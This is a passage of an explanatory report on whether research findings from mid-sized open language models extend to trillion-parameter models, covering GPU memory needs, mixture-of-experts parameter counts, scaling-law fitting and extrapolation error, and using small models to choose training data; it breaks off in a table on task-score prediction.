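# Whether findings from mid-sized open language models hold for much larger models

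## What fits in GPU memory, and which models that leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Researchers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters in millions (M), billions (B) or trillions (T). Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, inspect and alter the model. Such a model is called open, even if its developer keeps the training data secret.

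Open models range from a few million parameters to almost three trillion. Many academic groups work with mid-sized ones, roughly 7B to 70B parameters, because these fit on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks. A researcher with a single 80 GB GPU might use Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B to study in-context learning, in which a model applies a rule from worked examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. Each example is called a demonstration, or shot. The researcher might give the model demonstrations of an unfamiliar labelling rule and find that it follows the rule less reliably on new cases when the rule conflicts with its prior, the answer it would give from training alone. Readers of the paper will want to know whether a model with 1T parameters does the same, but the researcher can't load one to find out.

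### Weights, prompts and training

To run a model at full speed, the GPU has to hold all of its parameters, or weights. The memory needed is the parameter count times the bytes per parameter, so an 8B model takes 16 GB at the common precision of 16 bits (two bytes). Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes 4 GB.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Full training with Adam |
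|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 405B | 810 GB | 203 GB | 6,480 GB |
| 1T | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16,000 GB |

An 80 GB GPU has room for just under 40B parameters at 16 bits. A 70B model fits on one only if quantized, and a 1T model needs seven even at 4 bits.

The prompt takes memory too. In each layer of a standard transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the attention mechanism compares the newest token with every earlier one by means of two stored vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing these vectors at every step would be slow, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache, whose size is

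2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 covers keys and values. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of its vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so at 16 bits each token adds 131,072 bytes to the cache. A prompt of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of key-value heads and the same head dimension but 80 layers, so its cache grows by 327,680 bytes per token. It reaches about 42 GB at 128,000 tokens, or 43 GB at the model's full window of 131,072.

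GPU memory limits the number of demonstrations as well as the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits leaves 64 GB of the card free, enough for more tokens than the model accepts in one prompt. The 70B model at 8 bits leaves only 10 GB, enough for about 30,000 tokens. If each demonstration is a short document of 500 tokens with its label, about 60 fit. At 4 bits, the same card holds about 270, minus the space the software itself takes up. So a researcher who moves from 8B to 70B on one card gets a model about nine times as large but has to use lower precision, and often a shorter prompt.

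Published work on in-context learning often stays far below these limits. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models of 8B to 14B adapt to demonstrations in prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. Its held-out tests allowed between 2 and 55 demonstrations, depending on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 1,024-token cache takes up 0.13 GB. Applying these results to a 1T model with a thousand demonstrations therefore means extrapolating to both a larger model and a longer prompt.

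Training costs much more than running. Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, needs about 16 bytes per parameter in the usual mixed-precision set-up:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

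Fully training an 8B model takes 128 GB of memory, not counting intermediate results, and on the same basis an 80 GB card can train a model of at most 5B parameters. Many researchers instead freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, which is called low-rank adaptation.

A range of model sizes such as "25M to 8B" can cover two rather different sets of experiments. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a 25M model from scratch on one 80 GB GPU, along with the auxiliary networks they used to inspect it. For Llama 3.1 8B, they downloaded an auxiliary network that the company Goodfire had already trained, and they used low-rank adapters when they altered the model itself.

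### What "much larger" means in late 2026

The largest open models now have several hundred times as many parameters as an 8B model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8T parameters according to its *Kimi K3* model card. The company called it the largest open-weight system in the world, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). It overtook the 1.6T DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team announced the same month that it would open the 2.4T Qwen3.8, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In November Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It also has 2.8T parameters. The largest European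 open model is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI. It has 1.05T parameters, and its weights came out in October.

Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that each token in Mistral Large 4 goes through 4 of 128 experts, plus one that every token passes through. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* documentation lists 49B active parameters, those used to process a given token, out of 1.05T in total. Some reports say 52B. According to Maier, the higher figure also includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into vectors and back.

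Activating only a few parameters per token does little to reduce the memory a mixture-of-experts model needs, because the next token may go to different experts and all of them have to stay in memory. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), the quantized version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs. Four B200s hold roughly 720 GB, and at 4 bits the weights alone take up 525 GB. Kimi K3 at the same precision needs 1,400 GB, or eighteen 80 GB cards.

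Closed models are even harder to place by size, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compared five open models with three closed ones, and its results table lists total sizes of 375B to 975B for the open models but leaves the closed models' sizes blank. Researchers can still compare a closed model's answers with those of open models, but without knowing its size, they can't tell how far they are extending a trend measured in open models.

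Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best scores on a general index of model ability at several levels of hardware. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it. The best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by only three points, so by this measure a researcher loses far more ability by staying on one GPU than by staying with open weights. But the index combines benchmark scores, and a 23-point gap is weak evidence of whether a particular effect of demonstrations is present in both the weaker and the stronger models.

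### Total and active parameters as measures of size

To extend a finding to larger models, a researcher usually plots it against model size and continues the line. A dense model has only one size to plot because it uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model has two, its total parameter count and the number of parameters it uses per token. The total can be much larger than the number used.

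| Model | Total | Active | Total, relative to 8B | Active, relative to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 70B | 9× | 9× |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128B | 128B | 16× | 16× |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B | 41B | 84× | 5× |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 32B | 125× | 4× |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05T | 49B | 131× | 6× |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 350× | 13× |

Total and active parameter counts can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025) has fourteen times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but activates fewer than half as many. Mistral Medium 3.5 is a dense model that VRLA Tech's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released* describes as the easier of two Mistral models to host, yet it activates more parameters per token than the 2.8T Kimi K3. An academic group with a 70B dense model is already working with more active parameters than Mistral Large 4 has.

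Whether size is measured in total or active parameters also changes the slope of a trend. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer builds with nearly the same data and method. NVIDIA lists the sizes of one family, Mistral 3, which runs from small dense models up to Mistral Large 3. Between the 14B dense model and Large 3, the total parameter count grows by a factor of 48 and the active count by a factor of 3. If a test score rose from 60 to 75 between these two models, and rose linearly with the logarithm of size, it would gain about 9 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters, but 32 for each tenfold increase in active parameters. Extending both lines to a model with the proportions of Kimi K3 would give a predicted score of 80.5 based on total parameters and 88 based on active parameters.

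A model's active parameter count determines how much computation it does per token, and its total count determines how much it can store. A finding about recall of rare facts might therefore depend on the total, while one about multi-step reasoning might depend more on the active count, but this hypothesis needs testing for each finding. Since neither count suits every purpose, a careful study can report both.

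Neither total nor active parameter count reliably ranks the performance of models from different developers. The 375B model in *K2-Horizon* had the fewest total parameters of the five open models compared and tied for the fewest active parameters, at 23B. It still led the open models on two benchmarks and came second on eight more. Differences in training data and method can outweigh a twofold difference in size, so studies of size are better off comparing models within one family where possible.

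### Five kinds of finding

Whether a result carries over to a larger model also depends on the kind of claim. A score, the direction of a trend, the ranking of two methods, the existence of a mechanism and the absence of an ability can each fail to carry over in a different way. Most of the examples here come from experiments by Sorensen and colleagues on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-3-12b and Qwen3-14B. They compared the base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, with the post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions. They then applied their own method, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on many tasks that have more than one valid answer.

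One model's score on one test is evidence about larger models only when it is fitted to a curve with scores from models of other sizes. After Spectrum Tuning, Qwen3-14B correctly predicted individual people's answers to a values survey 44.3% of the time, but nobody would expect a 1T model to get the same score.

A claim about only the direction of a trend, such as whether a quantity rises or falls with more demonstrations or training, is weaker and should hold for a wider range of models. Sorensen and colleagues asked whether post-training makes models worse at following demonstrations that conflict with their priors. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7. On the multiple-choice tasks, the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models had worse loss (the average error in predicting the next token) in all 50 comparisons. Llama's was worse in 11, level in 11 and better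 in 3. This difference might be because Llama was the smallest of the three models and the harm grows with size, or because Meta used a lighter form of post-training. The study tested only one size from each family, so the data cannot separate these explanations, which lead to different expectations for a 1T model.

Many engineers mainly need to know whether method A beats method B. That ranking can hold even as both scores rise, but it can also flip, for instance when the weaker method improves faster with size or when both approach a perfect score. In one test, Sorensen and colleagues asked models for 100 answers to an open-ended request, without demonstrations, and counted the distinct valid ones. With Spectrum Tuning, the average was 40.5 for Gemma, 32.2 for Qwen and 37.4 for Llama, compared with 6.2, 10.1 and 24.0 without it. Spectrum Tuning did better in all three families, but its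 advantage ranged from more than sixfold for Gemma to about one and a half times for Llama. The size of the advantage in a 1T model would depend partly on how the developer trained the version used for comparison.

Some findings are about mechanisms inside a network. Suresh and colleagues, for example, reported that typing errors in a prompt activate additional internal features. One well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism exists in an 8B model, but a larger model may produce the same behaviour differently, and its design may differ as well. Of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, 69 use what SemiAnalysis identifies as a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a key and a value for every token. The cache formula for Llama does not apply to those layers, and a mechanism that consists of one Llama attention head attending to a particular earlier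 token may have no direct counterpart in them.

Claims that a model lacks an ability are the least likely to hold for larger models. Some task scores stay near chance in smaller models and rise sharply in larger ones, which researchers call emergence, so a failure at 8B is poor evidence that a 1T model would fail. It may even be poor evidence about the 8B model, because a single success with a better prompt would show that the model has the ability. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time when the prompt only described the task. With three demonstrations added, the same models produced more distinct valid answers than their post-trained versions did.

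### How papers word the leap

Authors discuss whether their findings hold for models they did not test in a sentence or two, often near the end of the paper. Suresh and colleagues are confident, describing their results as consistent from 25M to 8B, "suggesting that our general mechanistic findings will hold for larger models as well". But they tested only two models across that 320-fold range, and the two differ in much besides size. The 25M model reads text one character at a time and learned only from simple children's stories, whereas Llama 3.1 8B is a general-purpose model. Two models this different cannot show how a mechanism changes with size, and a 1T model would be 125 times the size of the larger one.

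Part of their case extends past 8B, because they also measured how typing errors affect test accuracy in two closed OpenAI models. With errors in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell by about 16 points, GPT-4o mini's by 7 and GPT-5-thinking-nano's by 5. Typing errors therefore lowered accuracy in all three models, but by different amounts. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its two models, and Suresh and colleagues had no access to their internals, so the expectation about mechanisms has no support from any model above 8B.

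Sorensen and colleagues are more reserved about their method. They name "scaling SPECTRUM TUNING to larger models and more data" as future work and don't predict the outcome. They are less cautious about the harm done by current post-training. In the conclusion they write that it "can systematically hurt these properties", and experiments on models of 8B to 14B parameters are enough to support a claim about what can happen. In the abstract they drop the "can" and write that current post-training techniques "hurt models' ability to flexibly steer in-context". They give no range of sizes there, so a reader could easily take the claim to include models seventy times larger than any in the experiments.

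## How a trend across model sizes is fitted, extended and tested

To forecast a measurement for a 1T model, a researcher needs the same measurement at several smaller sizes, a formula that connects them (a scaling law), and evidence that the formula holds at larger sizes. Most work on scaling laws concerns the loss of base models, but researchers also use them for other quantities, such as how easily irrelevant text in the prompt distracts a model.

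### Power laws and irreducible loss

The simplest scaling law is a power law,

E(N) = aN^b,

where E is an error or a loss, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. If the error falls with size, b is negative. Every doubling of N multiplies E by the same factor, 2^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log E = log a + b log N,

which is a straight line with slope b. The researcher can therefore plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of size, find the straight line that passes closest to the points, and continue it to the right. As an invented example, suppose a family of models gets 40% of questions wrong at 1B and 20% at 16B. The error halves when size grows sixteenfold, so b is −0.25, and at 1,024B the law gives an error of 7.1%.

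A pure power law falls towards zero as N grows, but a language model's loss can't, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. Many laws therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, as a floor that the curve approaches. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists both versions among the standard forms. The floor has little effect near the measured sizes but a large one far beyond them. In the invented example, a curve with a floor of 10% also passes exactly through both measurements, but at 1,024B it gives an error of 11.9%, compared with 7.1% for the pure power law.

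For the loss of base models, the most widely used formula has separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised this formula in 2022, and it is often called Chinchilla, after their model. Enlarging the model without adding data reduces only the second term. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. If the developer splits the budget optimally between model size and data, the loss above L∞ is itself a power law in computation, with exponent −αβ/(α + β).

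The choice of formula can matter more than the quality of the fit. *Skaling* (2026) reports a test of several formulas that were fitted to training runs using little compute, then used to predict the loss of 112 runs using much more. The formula it proposes, which couples the size and data terms instead of adding them, had an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla formula's error was 3.9 times as large on the same runs.

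### Three scores that fit two curves

Task accuracy has a floor, because guessing gives a model some correct answers, and a ceiling of 100%, or lower if the answer key contains mistakes. Researchers therefore often fit an S-curve, which starts flat, rises and levels off. The middle of an S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

Another invented example shows how much depends on telling them apart. Three models from one family, with 1B, 4B and 16B parameters, score 30%, 40% and 50% on a test. Let x be the number of fourfold increases in size since 1B, so that x is 0, 1 and 2 for the three models. The straight line

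accuracy = 30 + 10x

fits all three scores exactly. So does an S-curve with a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 60%:

accuracy = 20 + 40 / (1 + 3^(1−x))

| Size | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5M | 10% | 21.4% |
| 1B | 30% | 30% |
| 4B | 40% | 40% |
| 16B | 50% | 50% |
| 64B | 60% | 56% |
| 256B | 70% | 58.6% |
| 1,024B | 80% | 59.5% |

At about 1T the two forecasts are more than 20 points apart. Both curves have zero error on the measured scores, so we can't use fit to choose between them. Any other S-curve of this type whose floor and ceiling are equally far from 40% can also pass through the same three points. One from 10% to 70% gives 66.5% at 1,024B, and one from 0% to 80% gives 70.8%.

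Testing smaller models takes little compute and can help slightly, since the line and the first S-curve differ by 11 points at 62.5M parameters. If every question has five options, a model that guesses will score 20%, so the researcher knows the floor without testing any models. But the forecast at 1T depends on the ceiling, and a real curve may not be as symmetrical as this S-curve. Only larger models give direct evidence about where the scores level off.

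Lee and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in curves that look flat, where the error may have nearly reached its floor or may not yet have begun to fall. Some curves also rise for a while and then fall again. A single best-fitting curve shows only one possibility, so Lee and colleagues trained a network on a wide variety of artificial scaling curves to produce a range of forecasts. This range can still miss a new bend after the last measured point if the curve was already falling there. Their training examples never included such bends, because they judged them too hard to predict from the earlier part of the curve.

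### How small errors grow with distance

Measured scores are never exact, and extending a line magnifies their errors. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a standard result from regression to work out by how much. When a researcher fits a straight line to K measurements by least squares, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight of measurement j is

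h_j = 1/K + (t − ū)(u_j − ū) / S,

where u_j is the logarithm of the size of model j, ū is the average of these logarithms, t is the logarithm of the target size, and S is the sum of the squares of all the distances u_j − ū. The further t lies from the middle of the measured range, the larger the weights on the smallest and largest models.

In the example with three scores, if we count size in fourfold steps, the 1B, 4B and 16B models are at 0, 1 and 2, and the 1,024B target is at 5. The weights are −5/3, 1/3 and 7/3. If the 16B score is one point too high by chance, the forecast rises by 2.3 points. The same error at 4B raises it by a third of a point, and at 1B it lowers the forecast by 1.7 points.

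If each model answered 500 questions, the choice of questions alone would give each score a standard error of about 2.2 points. The straight line's forecast would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points at 64B and 6.3 points at 1,024B, so its 95% interval at 1,024B would be roughly 68% to 92%. The S-curve's forecast of 59.5% is outside that interval. Such an interval is reliable only if the formula is right, and here the choice of formula is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of questions.

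The same reasoning applies to power laws. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less certain as the logarithmic distance from the measured range grows, and that estimating the irreducible loss adds further uncertainty. Lourie and colleagues saw this when they fitted the same law several times to independent samples of 128 training runs at each of four sizes, from 4M to 34M. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. At large enough sizes, the term that depends on size is close to zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated irreducible loss.

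### Tuning the small models

Lourie and colleagues studied why scaling laws seem to break down in very small models. Earlier researchers had found that laws based on models of 100M parameters or fewer were unreliable, and many concluded that experiments need bigger models. Lourie and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 4M to 268M parameters, each about twice the size of the last. They fitted laws to the four sizes up to 34M, used the 67M and 134M sizes to make decisions about their method, and kept the 268M size for the final test.

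Their explanation is hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, is the best known. Lourie and colleagues varied seven such settings at random, trained a model with each combination, and took the best loss at each size. How many combinations they tried decided whether they found a law at all:

- With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible.
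- With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
- With 256, it was accurate.

Other choices mattered less. Researchers disagree about which parameters to count, such as whether to include the layer that turns tokens into vectors, but all six ways of counting gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made the forecasts far more precise, though a law was visible without it. With thorough tuning and a lowered learning rate, the forecast loss at 268M parameters was typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character.

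Good combinations are rarer in small models. At 4M, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. At these rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of including at least one such combination at 4M and a 73% chance at 134M. Too little tuning will therefore usually leave the small models further from their best loss than the larger ones. This adds noise and can make the fitted curve too steep, so that the forecast for a large model is too optimistic.

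Larger models also have fewer settings that matter. Lourie and colleagues estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. This number fell towards one as models grew. They calculated that, if random differences between runs are ignored, about 14 tries with one effective hyperparameter get as close to the best loss as 100 tries with two, or about 860 with three.

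Small models can be tuned extensively because each run takes little computation. If training data grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of size, so one run at 1B parameters takes as much as 64 runs at 134M or 65,536 runs at 4M. A 4M model trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

Trying 256 combinations of settings on a 1T model is infeasible, so developers have to choose its settings using smaller models. But the best learning rate usually changes with width, the length of the vectors inside the network. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that if all layers share one learning rate, the size of an update relative to the weights it changes depends on layer width. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps this ratio roughly constant by rescaling the starting weights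 of the hidden layers and dividing their learning rate by the width. A developer who finds a good learning rate at width 256 can then train a model at width 4,096 using a sixteenth of that rate in the hidden layers.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, which searches for separate settings for different parts of a 50M-parameter network and transfers them to a 1B-parameter model. Such transfer has limits. According to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), μP accounts for larger models but not directly for training on more data, and some developers instead fit a power law to the best learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts weight decay, a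 setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the best learning rate under μP as only "fairly consistent" across widths. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many methods work reasonably well because large models tolerate imperfect settings.

A trend across the sizes of a model family partly reflects how carefully the developer tuned each model, which someone who downloads the family cannot control.

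### When the forecast depends on the floor

Lourie and colleagues then tried their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. These layers rescale the vectors that pass through them. The original 2017 design put them after the step that adds each sub-layer's output back to its input (post-norm). Later designs put them before the sub-layer (pre-norm), which made training more stable, and pre-norm became the usual choice.

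For post-norm, which is harder to tune, Lourie and colleagues trained 511 models at 4M parameters, 512 at 34M and 128 at 134M. For pre-norm, they trained 128 at each size. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of 1B runs. They first fitted a law for each design to the two smaller sizes and tested it at 134M, where the pre-norm law predicted the results very well and the post-norm law reasonably well. Then they refitted both laws to all three sizes and extended them to larger models.

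Pre-norm was better across the measured range. The prediction for larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share the same irreducible loss. The fit predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead if they did, and that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each had its own. Both versions of the fit had predicted the held-out 134M models about equally well, so those results did not show which assumption was better.

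Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was ahead where the laws were most reliable, it was easier to tune, and it kept its lead if both designs approach the same final loss. The field had already reached the same conclusion, which weakens the case study, since anyone who knows the right answer may find it easier to settle on the assumption that leads to it. If the question were still open, a researcher with the same curves would have to report that the forecast for large models depends on the final loss assumed for each design.

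The method also covers only changes to the model. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to score about the same on tasks, even if their designs differ. Lower loss for the same compute is therefore a good reason to prefer a design, although many task scores change less regularly with size than loss does. If the training data changes, equal loss no longer implies equal ability, and Lourie and colleagues do not claim that their approach works in that case.

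### Choosing training data with small models

Developers nevertheless routinely use small models to choose training data. They train one small model on each candidate dataset, then train the large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. This method only requires the datasets to rank in the same order at both sizes.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often the better of two datasets for a smaller model was also better at 1B, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4M to 1B, with three random starting points for each. The ranking at 150M was right for about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

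Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting a curve for each dataset and extending it to 1B parameters. For the same amount of computation, none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size. Extending the curves can in principle show that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot, and the curves did cross frequently. Extrapolation errors seem to have cancelled out this advantage.

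Small models fail nearly every question on some tests, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the data. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can reveal differences between datasets at much smaller model sizes. On two programming benchmarks, scoring the small models by this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct decisions from little better than chance to about 80%. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

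Magnusson and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every dataset at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the comparison misleading, because different datasets need different settings and a developer would tune the large model for the dataset it is trained on. They trained 125M-parameter models on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

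A formula for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on a validation text by approximately

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient on the training data, v is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term reflects how well the training data matches the validation text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh the first and reverse the order of two datasets.

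Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual one. This makes the models worse, but they are only used to rank datasets. The researchers compared the small models' rankings of 23 datasets with those of a larger model that they had tuned separately for each dataset. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 for all three small models at rates below 0.0001. Wang and colleagues also proved that low learning rates preserve the order of datasets in a much simpler model, but the proof does not cover transformers.

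The two studies agree more closely than their figures suggest, since ordering 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8 under common assumptions. Both test models only up to 1B parameters, roughly seven to fourteen times the size of their small models (70M to 150M), so neither shows whether a dataset that performs best at 1B would still do so at 1T.

### Comparing models from different families

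Researchers who cannot train their own models have to use published ones, and few developers release enough sizes to fit a curve. Filling the gaps with models from other developers, or with an older generation from the same developer, distorts the trend because the models differ in data and method.

In an invented example, an older model family scores 40% at 1B and 45% at 10B, and a newer one scores 55% at 10B and 60% at 100B. Within each family, a tenfold increase in size adds 5 points. A single line through all four scores rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, but half of that rise comes from the difference between generations, because the larger models are also mostly the newer ones. At 1T this line predicts 70%, while the newer family's own trend predicts 65%.

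Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much such differences matter across 92 open base models with between 11M and 110B parameters. They trained one set of predictors to estimate benchmark scores from model size and the number of training tokens, and another that also used details of the design and training data. The extra information reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the error fell from 9.5 points to 6.9. The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful details. Models trained on a larger share of code tended to score better on programming, but when that share exceeded roughly a fifth to a quarter, they also tended to score worse on language tasks.

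The study's correlations come from models that developers chose to release, few of which had more than 50B parameters. Its predictors combine many decision trees, so they give flat predictions outside the range of their data and cannot extrapolate. The study is good evidence that size and token count leave out something important, but it provides no way to correct a forecast for a model with 1T parameters.

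The constants can differ between two families that follow the same formula. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. As models grew, the rate at which errors fell with more training approached a limit of 0.128 to 0.148, depending on the fit, for the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 0.074 to 0.091 for Meta's Llama 3. A line fitted to small Llama models and large Qwen models together would therefore be too steep for either family.

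A study that has to combine model families can fit a separate intercept for each family and check whether they share a slope. This requires at least two sizes per family, or three to detect curvature. Within a family, the larger models may also have been trained on more tokens, in which case a trend fitted to parameter count alone includes the effect of the extra text.

### Predicting the largest model before looking at it

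A curve that closely fits the measured sizes may not hold beyond them, as the example with three scores shows. The main test is to fit the curve without the largest model, then compare its forecast with that model's actual score. The researcher should choose the formula before making this comparison. If they try several and keep the one that best predicts the largest model's score, that model has helped choose the formula and can no longer test it. Lourie and colleagues avoided this problem by using some model sizes to make decisions and others for the final test.

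Tan and colleagues applied this test to reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B and measured the share of 500 new problems that each got wrong. For a model of size N that has used an amount X of computation or data, their main law is

log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).

The slope k(N) describes how quickly the error falls as training continues. It increases with model size but approaches the limit K. Tan and colleagues estimated K and N₀ from the models up to 32B and used them to predict the 72B model's slope. The prediction was close to the actual slope. With their constants for the base models, using ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 20% at 32B and 25% at 72B.

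This forecast covered only the slope. The law gives no formula for E(N), the height of the line, so it cannot predict the 72B model's score. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues present a second formula for the whole curve. They took its shared constants from the smaller models but calibrated two more on the 72B model itself. The curve then matched the 72B results well, which shows that the same shape still fits at that size, but this was not a blind prediction.

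The step from 32B to 72B is also short, a factor of 2.25. Other successful tests have covered modest distances too:

- Lourie and colleagues predicted loss at eight times their largest fitted size.
- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports forecasts of task accuracy with an average error below 3 points, for training runs with up to 6.7 times the computation of those used in the fit. If size and data grow together, that is about 2.6 times the size.
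- *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% in predicting loss for models of up to 7B and for mixtures of data that were not in the fit.

A successful test at eight times the fitted size makes another eightfold step more credible but gives much less support for the 125-fold step from 8B to 1T.

Testing a trend by leaving out the largest model is harder when the smaller ones score zero, because they show no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes adding hints to the questions so that small models get some of them right. The method uses only the smallest models in a family to fit a formula that predicts accuracy from computation and hint level. It then sets the hint level to zero to predict the accuracy of the larger models.

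The test also needs enough questions. In the example with three scores, suppose the researcher can run a fourth model, at 64B. The straight line predicts a score of 60% and the S-curve predicts 56%. With 500 questions per model, the difference between a forecast and the new score has a standard error of about 4 points. This is as large as the gap between the two forecasts, so a score of either 60% or 56% would be compatible with both curves. Roughly 2,000 questions per model would halve the standard error, and the 64B score could then begin to distinguish the two curves, whose forecasts differ by 20 points at 1T.

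## Whether task scores of larger models can be predicted from smaller ones

Most people who read a paper about an 8B model care less about loss than about whether a 1T model would solve the problems the 8B model got wrong. Loss falls smoothly with size in most well-tuned model families, but scores on individual tasks may rise steadily, stay flat and then jump, or fall.

### From token probabilities to a score

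Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token matches. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. Raising the per-token probability to 0.95 raises this to 60%, so a gain of 15 points per token produces a gain of 49 points per answer.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. If the loss is ℓ on every token of a ten-token answer, the probability is e^(−ℓ) for each token and e^(−10ℓ) for the whole answer. The table shows this for an invented model family whose loss on answer tokens halves with every sixteenfold increase in size.

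| Size | Loss per answer token | Each token right | All ten right | Expected correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5M | 1.0 | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0.02 |
| 1B | 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 3 |
| 16B | 0.25 | 77.9% | 8.2% | 41 |
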